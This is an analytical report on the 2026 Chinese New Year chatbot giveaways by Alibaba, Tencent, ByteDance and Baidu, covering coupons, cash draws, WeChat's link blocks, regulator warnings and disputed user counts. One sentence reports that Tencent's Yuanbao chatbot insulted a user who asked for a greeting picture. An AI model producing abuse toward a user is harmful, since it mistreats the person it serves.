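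The figure for older buyers is less certain. Alibaba has no full record of what people have bought from its competitors, so "first online purchase" may mean the first purchase on an Alibaba account. The referral coupons also gave young people a reason to install Qwen on a grandparent's phone and place the order for them. The grandparent would then count as a new online shopper without having learned to use the app. Even if all 1.56 million older buyers ordered for themselves, at one order each they would account for only about 1.3 percent of the 120 million orders.

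Alibaba also used television to reach families outside the big cities. Pekingnology reports that the company was the exclusive sponsor of New Year galas on the Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan stations. Qwen performed in the shows, including in a comedy sketch where it ordered a takeaway. This let viewers see how to order through the chatbot.

### Ordering after the coupons

On 3 June, after the last coupons had expired, Alibaba announced that other companies could run their own services inside the Qwen app, according to Wu (2026), in *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents*. KFC, Luckin and China Eastern Airlines had already launched services there, and the tea chain Mixue was among the first to begin testing. A customer could ask Qwen for a meal for two under 60 yuan, to pick up from the nearest KFC, and it would find and order a suitable one.

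A request that combines a price limit, a number of people and a location is harder for the language model to handle than the February orders for milk tea. Alibaba also planned for companies' services to remember customers' preferences and help with repeat purchases. Wu said it was still uncertain how well these services would work and whether consumers would want them.

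## Cash and prize draws by Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu

Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu gave away cash and prizes inside their chatbots. People could earn a chance to win by trying an AI feature, such as making a picture or writing a greeting. They didn't have to buy anything, whereas Alibaba's coupons were useful only to people who placed an order.

### Tencent's draws in Yuanbao

At Tencent's annual meeting on 26 January, its chairman, Pony Ma, said he hoped Yuanbao could recreate the success of WeChat's red envelopes, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes* (2026). Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* describes the giveaway as defensive, because people who got used to solving problems with a separate AI assistant might spend less time in WeChat.

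Tencent's campaign began at midnight on 1 February. Anyone with an up-to-date Yuanbao app could open the event page, draw for cash and move the winnings to a WeChat wallet. The top prize was a "Little Horse Card" worth 10,000 yuan, named for the coming Year of the Horse. Someone found the first one after 44 seconds, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*, which reproduces Tencent's closing figures. Tencent released 100 more cards on New Year's Eve, and they were gone within eight hours.

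Users could earn extra draws by giving Yuanbao AI tasks, such as debunking a health rumour that an older relative had forwarded, estimating the calories in a New Year feast or organising a film night for people in different places, Pekingnology reports. They also got one more draw for each person who claimed an envelope through their link, up to 30, according to 刺猬公社's *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026). The rush briefly brought down the app on 2 February.

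By midnight on 17 February, users had made more than 3.6 billion draws and completed more than 1 billion AI tasks. If Tencent had paid out its whole budget of 1 billion yuan through these draws, the average draw would have been worth 0.28 yuan, or about four US cents. The true average was probably lower, because Tencent also gave away envelopes in other parts of the app. If the app had 50 million daily users, roughly the level Tencent reported after the campaign, each would have made four or five draws a day.

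Most of the draws probably did not come from using AI. Tencent counted 210 million claims on shared envelopes. If each claim and each AI task earned one draw, invitations would account for about 6 percent of the draws and AI tasks for about 28 percent. The other two thirds would have come from elsewhere, perhaps from draws that people received just for visiting each day. Users did stay up until midnight to get the next day's envelopes. AI's share would be larger if a single task earned several draws.

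The tasks could be very easy. Tencent's billion tasks are "creations", mostly holiday pictures, and Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App* mentions more than 400 ready-made templates for them. The most popular template, "Money Full Bag", appealed to every age group. Choosing a template takes much less effort than thinking of a question for a chatbot. In the first days of the campaign, use of image generation rose 30-fold, and new users averaged more than eight rounds of questions and answers a day. The daily average is better evidence that people were talking to Yuanbao, but Tencent did not separate questions asked for a reward from those people would have asked anyway.

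Some envelopes opened only when the user gave the right blessing. Users had to supply a phrase containing the word "horse", complete a line, recite a poem or answer a question about music, maths or physics. Others shouted "giddy-up" at their phones. The surname Ma is written with the character for horse, so users also tried names such as Ma Dongmei, and these names spread as a joke. Users unlocked these envelopes more than 64 million times.

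On New Year's Eve, Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao produced insults after a user in Xi'an asked it for a greeting picture and requested several changes. Tencent blamed a fault in the model, fixed it and apologised, according to headlines collected on DoNews' *元宝*.

Tencent reported that 49 percent of active participants came from third-tier cities and smaller places, meaning those outside China's roughly 50 largest and richest cities. Well over half of China's people live in these places, so they were probably underrepresented.

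### Why the envelopes spread

*Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent’s Great AI Expectations* (Ma, 2026) describes work, neighbourhood, family and alumni group chats filling up with invitations saying that someone had "sent you a cash red envelope". Some groups expelled members for posting them. Other people set up "mutual-aid" groups to share links and claim each other's envelopes without annoying anyone else. WeChat blocked the links on 4 February, and Yuanbao then switched to passwords that people could copy and paste.

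Research by Yuan and colleagues on WeChat's own envelopes helps explain why cash spreads so easily through a group. Members may all send envelopes because it is New Year's Eve, or because they are all well off. To rule out such causes, the researchers compared people who had opened envelopes with the same total amount and number of shares, at the same point in the order, so that only chance decided who received more.

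The data cover about 174,000 groups between October 2015 and February 2016, with 7.3 million cases of someone receiving a share of an envelope. For each extra yuan received, 0.18 yuan went back to the group. This happened because more people gave, while the size of each person's gifts did not clearly rise. An extra yuan increased a recipient's chance of sending an envelope by about 0.3 percentage points. If 1,000 people each received one more yuan, about three more of them would send an envelope, and the group would get back roughly 185 yuan.

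The effect was stronger at festivals, at about 0.25 yuan compared with 0.13 at other times, although the difference was statistically clear only in the first ten minutes. In family groups it was 0.19 yuan. Among classmates and coworkers, there was no clear effect on the total sent over a day. A gift is therefore more likely to set off others in a family chat at the New Year than in a work chat. The study covered only groups that had exchanged at least three envelopes per member, so the effect is probably weaker in quieter groups.

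Even in these groups, a chain of gifts fades quickly. One yuan leads to 0.18 yuan in further gifts, which lead to about 0.03 yuan more. Tencent's links could travel further because the sender paid nothing and gained a draw whenever someone claimed. That reward probably explains more of the number of links shared than generosity does. It would also explain why the links filled work groups, where gifts did little to prompt other gifts.

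By Tencent's count, about 34 million users received shared envelopes and made 210 million claims, or roughly six each. The number of claims therefore greatly overstates how many people the invitations reached. Many of the links seem to have circulated among the same people, as would happen in the mutual-aid groups.

### A chatbot in the group chat

Tencent also used the campaign to introduce Yuanbao Pai, a group chat that includes the chatbot as a member. Pony Ma said users can create a group, or *pai*, and watch films or listen to music together in it (Cheng, 2026, *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition*). During a conversation, they can ask Yuanbao to check a rumour or plan a trip. From 14 to 16 February, they could also watch the NBA All-Star events there and ask the chatbot questions during the broadcast.

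Tencent handed out more than 11 million surprise envelopes in these groups, far fewer than the 210 million claims on shared envelopes. Its closing figures don't show how many people used the feature or whether they talked to one another.

Ma's article makes the best case against Yuanbao Pai. A person can switch to a cheaper taxi app alone, but moving a family chat requires the whole family to move. Subsidies can persuade people to try a new chat service, but their relatives are still on WeChat. Friends also chat mainly for company and may not want a chatbot to interrupt with a correct answer. Ma found the feature hard to understand as well. Its entry point at the bottom of the app led newcomers to something resembling a WeChat group.

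The holiday was the best time to test these objections, since families were in contact anyway and some were in different cities. Tencent kept developing the feature and released a desktop version in March. But in May, WeChat began letting users forward a group conversation to Yuanbao for a summary. People could then get the chatbot's help without asking their friends to leave WeChat, which is close to what the critics had wanted.

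### Doubao at the Spring Festival Gala

ByteDance held its draws in two phases. From 13 February, users could open an event page in Doubao and make a greeting, a portrait, an avatar, a blessing card or a short video. This earned them a draw for withdrawable cash, according to Deep News. Most prizes were tiny, though a few people posted screenshots of wins of 66.6 or 88.8 yuan. The top prize was 8,888 yuan, a lucky number in China.

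The second phase consisted of three rounds of draws during the Spring Festival Gala on 16 February, for cash and more than 100,000 technology prizes. Viewers had to generate an image or text with Doubao to receive anything, GMT8 Press reported, whereas in 2015 they had only needed to shake their phones.

ByteDance had little need for invitations because it could reach the Gala's television audience. According to official figures, an average of about 325 million people were watching at any given minute, with a peak above 400 million. The hosts repeatedly told viewers to open Doubao and make a greeting or an avatar. QuestMobile estimates that about 144.5 million people opened the app that day. If all of them had entered the draw for the 100,000 prizes, about one in 1,400 would have won.

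The show was also a long advertisement for ByteDance's models. Doubao's speech recognition helped translate song lyrics live, and the company's video model, Seedance 2.0, made some of the scenery. Cheng writes in *ByteDance turns Lunar New Year gala into an AI bonanza* that the directors requested a moving version of an ink painting of horses about a month before the show, when Seedance was only about 30 percent of the way through its training. The engineers drew key frames, had the model fill in the motion between them, and sometimes made 100 or more versions a week. The hosts waited until the end of a dance number about flower spirits to reveal that AI had made the images.

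ByteDance counted 1.9 billion AI interactions on New Year's Eve. Users made more than 50 million avatars and over 100 million greetings. If each took one interaction, they account for about 8 percent of the total. ByteDance did not define an interaction, so the rest may have been ordinary questions, corrections to earlier pictures or entries in the draws.

Sources also disagree about when the 1.9 billion interactions took place. Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, counts them over the broadcast, which lasted almost five hours, while Pekingnology and Cheng count them over the whole day. The average would be about 105,000 interactions a second over five hours, or about 22,000 over 24 hours.

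### What the load meant for computing

Doubao's load peaked at 63.3 billion tokens in one minute, when a host started the second round of draws. Tokens are the pieces of text, each about a word or less, that a language model reads and writes, and companies count them to measure how much work it does. The machine-written timeline in Caixin Global's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) gives the time of the peak as 9:46 pm, but gives the date as 9 February, a week before the show.

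Each token requires a large calculation on specialised chips. Tokens the model writes take more chip time than those it reads, because it writes them one after another but can read many at once. If a server could handle 50,000 tokens a second, a figure chosen only for illustration, the peak would have occupied about 21,000 servers. ByteDance had to have enough servers ready for that minute, even if many were idle an hour later, or make viewers wait.

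A cash draw is far easier to run than avatar generation. A company can decide the winning entries before the show, but it can't make someone's avatar until that person asks for it. An executive at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, estimated that an envelope request took less than one ten-thousandth of a TOPS (a trillion operations per second), while an AI picture took about ten TOPS. Cheng calls the picture "millions of times" more demanding, but the executive's figures support only "at least 100,000 times".

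During the 2021 Gala, ByteDance's video app Douyin handled 70.3 billion envelope interactions, according to EqualOcean's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner*, 37 times the number of AI interactions in 2026. But if each of the 50 million avatars took as much computing as 100,000 envelope requests, the avatars alone would have needed about 70 times the computing of the whole 2021 event.

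The peak looks less extraordinary when compared with the ordinary use of Doubao's models. EqualOcean puts their average use shortly before the Gala at 63 trillion tokens a day, or about 44 billion a minute. The busiest minute of the Gala was only about 45 percent above that. By 2 April the models were handling more than 120 trillion tokens a day (Cheng, 2026, *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*). That is an average of more than 83 billion a minute, which is higher than the Gala's peak.

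These daily totals include use by companies and software developers who build the models into their own products. It is unclear from the reports whether the 63.3 billion covers only the Doubao app. If it does, the Gala's load came on top of this other use, and the strain was much greater than the comparison suggests. Either way, the hard part was probably the sudden jump in demand when a host spoke to hundreds of millions of people at once.

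Pekingnology also repeats the claim that ByteDance's peak was a little over ten times OpenAI's average API throughput. The comparison is a poor guide to which company was doing more work, because it sets ByteDance's busiest minute against an average one at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also covers only use of its models through other companies' software, so it leaves out people chatting with ChatGPT.

### Baidu's rewards inside its search app

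Baidu started first, on 26 January, and continued until 12 March. Users of its search app could earn cash by trying features of Ernie Assistant, such as searching with a photo or making a video with AI. The largest gift was 10,000 yuan, the same as Tencent's. Baidu's total budget was half of Tencent's and was spread over 46 days, so it came to about 11 million yuan a day, compared with roughly 60 million for Tencent.

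The approach suited Baidu because its longtime users did not need to install another app or learn where to find it. KrASIA's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions* explains that Baidu was adding AI to an existing product while its competitors tried to build new ones. Baidu also encouraged sharing, and WeChat blocked its links too.

On 10 February, Baidu announced that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled since the campaign began, Caixin reported. Use of image generation had risen 50-fold and video generation 40-fold. The claim about monthly users doesn't fit Baidu's other numbers. Ernie reportedly had about 200 million monthly users before the campaign, so quadrupling would make 800 million, but Baidu claimed only a little over 700 million for the entire search app. The company may have been counting a narrower group, such as people who used Ernie for more than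 search.

The increases in pictures and videos are easier to believe, but they may have started from a small base. If 20,000 people a day had been making videos, a 40-fold rise would make it 800,000, or about one in 900 of the search app's monthly users. Baidu was paying people to try these features, so some increase was almost certain.

### What people learned to do

All three campaigns introduced people to AI as a way to make something for the holiday, but they differed in how much they required people to use it.

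| Chatbot | How people could earn a reward | What brought people in | What they practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Draws on the event page, with more for AI tasks and invitations | Messages from friends | Making pictures, asking questions, sharing links |
| Doubao | Making a picture, greeting or video | The Gala's hosts | Describing something and having AI make it |
| Ernie Assistant | Trying AI features in the Baidu app | The search app they already used | Searching with photos, making videos |

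Doubao tied its rewards most closely to AI, since viewers had to generate something before they could win. Yuanbao had more varied tasks, but if most of its draws came from visits and invitations, many people could collect money while barely using the chatbot. They would mostly have practised returning to the event page, which they had no reason to do after the campaign ended.

Some tasks were also useful after the holiday, such as asking Yuanbao to check a health rumour or using Baidu to identify something from a photo. These were more likely to become habits than making a New Year avatar. Alibaba's coupons had the further advantage of leaving people with linked accounts, as WeChat's envelopes had in 2014.

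Without such a link, a chatbot user has much less reason to stay. 网易's *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026), an analysis of Tencent's AI products, points out that people can keep several chatbots on their phones and use whichever works best, so a red envelope may get them to try an app but not to keep using it. By November, Tencent had substantially cut its spending on Yuanbao and was focusing on making the app more capable, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

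## Limits set by WeChat and by the market regulator

Most people in China chat on Tencent's WeChat, so the company could slow every campaign that relied on invitations, including its own. A week after Alibaba's coupons began, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the government agency that enforces competition and consumer law, called the companies in for a warning.

### WeChat blocks its sister app

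On 4 February, three days into Yuanbao's draws, people who tapped its invitations in WeChat got a warning page instead of an envelope and had to copy the link into a browser to continue. It was also the first day they could withdraw their winnings, according to *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* (Huang, 2026). WeChat explained that users had complained about a campaign that encouraged people to keep sending links to group chats.

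The rule it cited, on "induced sharing", was several years old. Chen's *New WeChat regulation on incentivized sharing and external links* translates the version that took effect in October 2019. That version bans rewards, including red envelopes and coupons, for sharing a link to an outside page, and bans telling users that sharing will improve their chances of winning. Yuanbao gave people an extra draw for each friend who claimed an envelope, which is almost exactly what the rule describes. Qwen's referral coupons would also have broken another clause, which bans links to rewards that people can collect only by downloading or opening a different app.

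On 2 February, the news site The Paper reported on an internal Tencent letter arguing that Yuanbao's campaign differed from the marketing WeChat opposed, because anyone could open a basic envelope without completing a task. That is a good answer to the charge that Yuanbao forced people to share, but the rule also covers rewards offered on top of a free gift. WeChat blocked the links on 4 February.

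Yuanbao switched to passwords, which are ordinary text, so WeChat had no link to block. Baidu made the same change after WeChat blocked its links on 5 February, Futu reported. WeChat later blocked the passwords from Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu as well.

| Chatbot | Giveaway began | WeChat's first block | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Assistant | 26 January | 5 February (links) | 10 days |
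| Yuanbao | 1 February | 4 February (links) | 3 days |
| Qwen app | 6 February | 6 February (codes) | less than a day |

Under the 2019 rules, a first offender could change its page and ask WeChat to restore access. Companies that repeatedly broke the rules or tried to get around a block could lose access permanently.

### Protecting users or controlling access?

WeChat's head of public relations said that it put users first and treated everyone equally. The block on Yuanbao is good evidence for this, since it hurt Tencent's own campaign. WeChat had previously accused the taxi company Didi and the retailer JD.com of breaking its rules, although Tencent owned stakes in both, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent’s WeChat blocks learning apps from incentivising users to spam*. Huang argues that an exception for Yuanbao would have destroyed WeChat's credibility in policing everyone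 else.

Critics have long suspected that WeChat also restricts links to protect itself from competitors. In 2019, WeChat banned links that offered rewards for sharing and named several competitors' apps, including ByteDance's news app Toutiao and two of its video apps, the South China Morning Post reported. Its October 2019 rules also ban links to services that resemble WeChat or do the same job, which has little to do with spam. Chen considers WeChat "very defensive" towards apps that might take its users.

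The dates in the table do not establish whether WeChat favoured Yuanbao over its competitors. Qwen had the least time before a block, but Baidu, also a competitor, had more than Yuanbao. WeChat had already dealt with two similar campaigns by 6 February, so it could act faster on Qwen's. Still, the first three days were valuable to Yuanbao, which briefly reached the top of Apple's free app chart while its links still worked.

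Futu's article argues that the blocks gave Yuanbao an advantage even though they applied to everyone. This is plausible because Tencent has other ways to bring WeChat users to its chatbot, such as the summaries of WeChat conversations that Yuanbao began offering in May. Alibaba would need Tencent's permission to offer anything similar.

The complaints about spam probably justified the blocks, since some groups were expelling members over the invitations. But Tencent writes the sharing rules, decides who has broken them and hears the appeals, while also competing with the companies it judges. Even if it treated every link alike, it could still benefit from controlling WeChat, which all the links had to pass through.

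### Blocking links under Chinese law

Chinese internet companies used to block one another routinely. WeChat banned some links to Alibaba and ByteDance, and shoppers on Alibaba's Taobao could not use WeChat Pay. In 2021 the government pressed the companies to open up, and WeChat began allowing such links in one-to-one chats, according to *WeChat begins to open its ‘walled garden’ to rivals* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

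The law bans only some blocking. Under SAMR's 2024 rules on online competition, a company may not single out another company and block its lawful content in a way that disrupts the other company's service and fair competition. It also may not hinder the spread of another company's app without good reason. When officials judge whether a company maliciously made its product incompatible with another's, they can consider whether it targeted a particular business, treated everyone alike and followed industry practice, and how the block affected consumers.

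On those tests, WeChat could defend a ban on paid sharing much more easily than a ban on all links to Qwen. The rule against paid sharing was general, it predated the giveaways, and WeChat had enforced it against Tencent's own app. Its breadth may be harder to defend. The complaints were mainly about group chats, but WeChat stopped Yuanbao's links from opening directly anywhere in the app, so people could no longer send a working link even to a relative or friend who wanted it.

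In the same week as the summons, SAMR released non-binding antitrust guidelines for internet platforms. They list restricting links as an example of abuse, but only if the company dominates its market and has no good reason for the restriction. Protecting consumers can be a good reason, but the fact that competitors do the same generally is not.

A company that illegally interferes with another's online service can be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) lists the main actions against Chinese platforms between January and April, and none concerns WeChat's blocks.

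### The February summons

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) met seven platform companies on Friday, 13 February, and published a notice the next day. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) lists them as Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, the delivery service that handled Qwen's tea orders. SAMR told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, and to keep their promotions in order. It also told them to eliminate what Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026) translates as "involutionary" competition.

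Some reports give 14 February as the date of the summons, probably because they use the date of the notice.

A summons of this kind is a formal warning and carries no fine. Since October 2025, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has expressly allowed officials to call in the managers of a company suspected of breaking it and ask for an explanation and a plan to improve. Chinese regulators had already used such meetings for years.

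It is less clear how far the summons was about chatbots. All four companies in the hongbao war were on the list, and the meeting took place in the middle of their campaigns. But as Cheng reports it, the notice refers to promotions in general and does not mention AI. The list also included JD.com and Meituan, which both deliver food but were not among the main companies in the chatbot contest, and it named Douyin rather than Doubao. CMS writes that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI red envelopes, while a summary in Caixin attributes the regulators' attention to the giveaways.

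The agency probably had both in mind. Qwen's coupons promoted a chatbot, but they also brought a large number of subsidised orders to food delivery, an industry SAMR had spent the previous year trying to calm.

### Involution and the food delivery war

*Neijuan*, or involution, is the government's word for competition so costly that it harms the competitors and their suppliers. Companies cut prices to match one another, and none gains a lasting lead. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Politburo promised to prevent such competition, and in March 2025 Premier Li Qiang raised it in his annual report to the legislature, according to a timeline in Caixin's *Beijing Summons E-Commerce Giants Over Excessive Competition* (2026). The campaign against involution also covers makers of solar panels, batteries and electric cars.

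In 2025, JD.com entered the food delivery market, where Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me were already competing, and all three spent heavily on subsidies. China Policy's *food delivery platforms urged to regulate excessive subsidies* reports that the price war eventually pushed costs onto restaurant owners and raised worries about food safety.

A Beijing restaurant owner surnamed Wang told Huanqiu about losing more than 5,000 yuan in ten days after a delivery platform put a braised pork meal into a special promotion. The meal normally sold for 28 yuan and cost about 15.8 yuan to make, but the restaurant received only 9.9 yuan for each of the roughly 1,000 it sold in that time. Some platforms could change a restaurant's prices without asking, under agreements that let them run its online shop. A March 2026 notice by Beijing regulators described another case, in which a shop received 1.25 yuan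 for a portion of dumplings priced at 18 yuan.

SAMR summoned the three delivery companies in May 2025 and again in July. In September, it said it was watching for subsidies large enough to distort prices. *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (Bao, 2026) describes the February meeting as the third and broadest such intervention in a year.

Qwen's coupons raised the question behind the whole campaign, which is who pays for a discount.

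### Can a free chatbot be sold below cost?

A free chatbot operates below cost because each answer uses computing power, and adding a 25 yuan coupon makes the price negative. If Chinese law banned all sales below cost, the four companies would have been breaking it before the giveaways began, and so would the makers of most free apps.

The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, has a narrower ban. Article 14 prohibits platforms from forcing their sellers, directly or through indirect pressure, to price below cost in a way that disrupts competition. *2025年《反不正当竞争法》修订内容对照表* (Lifang & Partners, 2025) gives the full text alongside the old law. Huang Yong, an expert quoted by Xinhua (2025), thought the ban addressed the core problem of platforms using their control over traffic to coerce sellers.

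Article 14 is aimed at platforms that force shops to sell at a loss. Suppose a milk tea costs a shop 10 yuan to make and sells for 18. If Alibaba makes the shop pay for 10 yuan of the discount, the shop receives 8 yuan and loses 2 on every cup. If Alibaba covers the whole discount, the shop still receives 18 yuan, less its usual fees. Morgan Stanley's estimate treats the full coupon as Alibaba's own expense, and if that is right, the coupons probably did not break this rule. The article is even less relevant to Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, whose cash draws did not require a shop to sell anything.

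Antitrust law does apply when a company bears the losses itself, but only if it dominates a market. In its guidelines, SAMR warns such companies against using excessive subsidies, or money from another part of the business, to sell below cost and shut out competition. Officials would look at whether the company was driving out competitors and could profit unfairly once they had gone. In SAMR's example, a platform offers free entry and large subsidies for far longer than is reasonable, then raises its fees after a competitor leaves.

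That would be hard to show for chatbots in February 2026, because several rich companies were competing and users could switch within minutes. The guidelines also accept a promotion of reasonable length, or help for a new product entering the market, as a possible justification. The better argument for intervening is that smaller developers had no shopping or advertising business to pay for their own gifts. But they would still have to show that one of the large companies was dominant, which is difficult because those companies were competing with one another.

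Other rules are more relevant to the giveaways. The 2024 rules on online competition allow special offers for new users for a reasonable period, so a coupon for newcomers does not count as unfair treatment of other users. For sales promotions with a prize draw, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law caps the top prize at 50,000 yuan and bars companies from changing the prizes midway without good reason. The largest cash prizes were 10,000 yuan, well under the cap. If the cap also applies to draws in a free app, it may explain why ByteDance offered the use of a Mercedes-Benz rather than the car itself.

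### What changed afterwards

The giveaways continued after the summons. Alibaba offered Qwen users more coupons on the day SAMR published its notice, and the last ones ran until 3 March. ByteDance held its Gala draws as planned. The companies may have dropped other plans or become more careful about their terms, but any such effect was too small to see from outside.

The companies had little to fear from the fines, which Article 14 caps at 2 million yuan even in a serious case. That would pay for 80,000 of Alibaba's coupons, and on the first day users placed that many orders about every four minutes. Displeasing a regulator can still matter a great deal to a Chinese company, because it can lead to larger investigations. In April, SAMR fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan for food safety failures, more than Alibaba's announced budget for the coupons.

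Later rules still focused on sellers. In a notice of 25 March, SAMR told local officials to look for platforms that use subsidies, red envelopes and other promotions to force merchants to sell below cost. The notice names AI as a new industry that needs protection and does not list chatbot giveaways as a problem. New rules on platform pricing took effect in April. They ban low-price dumping and forbid platforms from forcing merchants to cut prices, but they are also general rules for online platforms.

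CMS's list of enforcement actions up to late April includes the February summons but no penalty for an AI promotion. Beijing's city regulators summoned 12 platforms in March, mostly over travel and delivery services. On 11 June, during a major sales festival, they summoned six shopping platforms, including Taobao, Tmall and Douyin.

The June complaints could have applied to a chatbot giveaway. The South China Morning Post reported that some companies had advertised huge subsidy campaigns but spent less than they promised. Xiaohongshu, a social media and shopping app, had run a prize draw without telling users their chances of winning.

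## Why the counts of new users disagree

People kept trying the chatbots in February despite WeChat's blocks and the regulator's warning, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many. The best-known figure is for Qwen. *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* (Pan and Chen, Reuters, 4 March) reported that Qwen's mobile app had 203 million monthly users in February, up from 31.05 million in January. Both numbers came from AICPB, which ranked the app third in the world, behind ChatGPT and Doubao.

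Xsignal, another tracker, counted far more users than AICPB. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a half-year review for the newspaper Beijing News, uses Xsignal's data to put Qwen at 72 million monthly users in January and 322 million in February. Alibaba Cloud also gives a higher figure than AICPB, with more than 300 million monthly users "across all platforms" as of February. KrASIA reported that Alibaba had already claimed more than 100 million before the holiday.

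| Who counted | What the count covers | Before the holiday | February | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB | Mobile app | 31.05 million | 203 million | 6.5 times |
| Xsignal | App and website for Doubao, probably also for Qwen | 72 million | 322 million | 4.5 times |
| Alibaba | All platforms | over 100 million | over 300 million | about 3 times |

The highest starting count of Qwen's users is more than three times the lowest, while the highest February count is only 1.6 times the lowest. The increase varies less, from about 170 million people to 250 million.

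### Daily users

The trackers disagree more about daily users. QuestMobile estimated that 58.5 million people opened Qwen on 6 February, when the coupons began, and 73.5 million the next day. According to Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026), AICPB put the app's peak at only 30 million daily users, on 16 February. *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a report for the Japanese bank Nomura, gives QuestMobile's figures by month instead of by day.

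| Chatbot | Busiest day, QuestMobile | Busiest day, AICPB | January average, QuestMobile | February average, QuestMobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 144.5 million | over 100 million | 74.5 million | 95.8 million |
| Qwen app | 73.5 million | 30 million | 5.7 million | 38 million |
| Yuanbao | 40.5 million | 50 million | 7 million | 17.2 million |
| Ernie, separate app | 0.83 million | no figure | about 0.6 million | 0.69 million |

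QuestMobile's figures of 73.5 million and 38 million can both be right, because the first is Qwen's number of users on a single day and the second is its daily average for February, which includes the days before the coupons, when fewer people used it. If Qwen had 5.7 million users on each of the first five days of February, it must have averaged about 45 million on the other 23.

AICPB's figures are harder to reconcile with these. Its highest daily count for Qwen is lower than QuestMobile's average for the whole month, so the two firms can't be counting the same thing in the same way. Stricter counting by AICPB alone doesn't explain the difference, because its figure for Yuanbao is higher than QuestMobile's.

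AICPB and QuestMobile also disagree about how much the Spring Festival Gala helped Doubao. AICPB's figure for the night of the show was about four times its figure for early February, which implies a starting point of roughly 25 million daily users. QuestMobile's count rose by only about 70 percent, from 84 million on 10 February. The lower starting point is difficult to believe because Pekingnology reported 155 million weekly users for late 2025. If only 25 million people had opened Doubao each day, the average weekly user would have opened it on little more than one day a week.

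Some confusion comes from how the trackers' figures are reported. Wallstreetcn's account of Morgan Stanley's analysis gives 17 million as both Qwen's number of daily users before the campaign and its average number of weekly users. Those could be equal only if the same people opened the app every day. Nomura's January average of 5.7 million daily users, from the same tracker, suggests that 17 million is the weekly figure. In that case, Qwen gained about 68 million daily users by 7 February, rather than the 56.5 million in the article.

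### Apps and websites

A tracker that covers only phone apps misses people who use a chatbot in a web browser. Shi and Guo warn of this problem with two video generators, whose customers may do most of their paid work on a computer. It applies to chatbots too, especially for people who use them at work.

Xsignal counts users of Doubao's website as well as its app, and its total is much larger than other counts. It reported 528 million monthly users in June, nearly 60 percent more than in January, which implies about 330 million in January. The Asia Society gave a figure of 163 million shortly before the holiday. QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users in May for all of China's "AI-native" apps together, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). Xsignal's figure for Doubao alone is higher, so the two firms must define a user very differently.

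Website use probably explains little of the disagreement about Qwen in February. The ranking site toolswithai's *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (2026) estimates that Qwen's website had 34.88 million visits in January and 31.59 million in February. One person can make many visits. If every visit came from a different person who never used the app, adding them to AICPB's count would give 66 million users in January, close to Xsignal's 72 million, but about 235 million in February, still 87 million short of Xsignal's figure. Web traffic also fell in the month when the gap between the two trackers' counts nearly tripled.

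The same test casts doubt on Alibaba's January figure of 100 million as a measure of Qwen's app and website, because even the generous total is only 66 million. "All platforms" may include computer software or Qwen features inside other Alibaba products. Quark, Alibaba's search and study app, is an obvious candidate because it has a very large audience. Xsignal lists Quark separately, so Quark can't account for the 322 million.

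### Ernie inside and outside Baidu's search app

The counts differ most for Baidu's chatbot. Baidu (2026) reported that Ernie Assistant had 202 million monthly users in December 2025, based on unaudited internal records. That is nearly 300 times the average of 690,000 daily users that QuestMobile reported for the separate Ernie app in February.

Comparing a monthly count with a daily one explains only part of the difference. The separate app's best week, from 9 to 15 February, brought 3.4 million users. Even if it had had four such weeks with no users in common, the monthly total would have been 13.6 million, less than 7 percent of Baidu's figure.

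Nearly all the others must have used the button in Baidu's search app, which had 679 million monthly users in December. KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth* reports that about 30 percent of those monthly users used Ernie. A tracker that records which apps people open can detect that someone opened Baidu, but it needs data from inside the app to show whether that person pressed the Ernie button or just looked up the weather.

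Morgan Stanley judged Baidu to be almost absent from the holiday contest. That is fair to Baidu's separate app, which gained only about 100,000 daily users over January, but less fair to its campaign, which paid people to use Ernie inside search. QuestMobile found that daily and weekly use of the search app fell during the giveaways, but a larger share of the remaining users could still have tried Ernie, and only Baidu has the records to check.

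The problem affects its competitors less. Michigan Public reported that people can message Doubao inside Douyin and use Yuanbao inside WeChat. A count of the separate apps may leave these users out.

### People, phones and brief visits

A "user" is often a device. Alibaba Cloud's software for measuring app use defines active users as the number of device IDs that log on. A Tencent product for running small programs inside larger apps also counts monthly users by device ID, and deleting and reinstalling the app gives the device a new ID, according to Tencent Cloud's *MAU* (2025).

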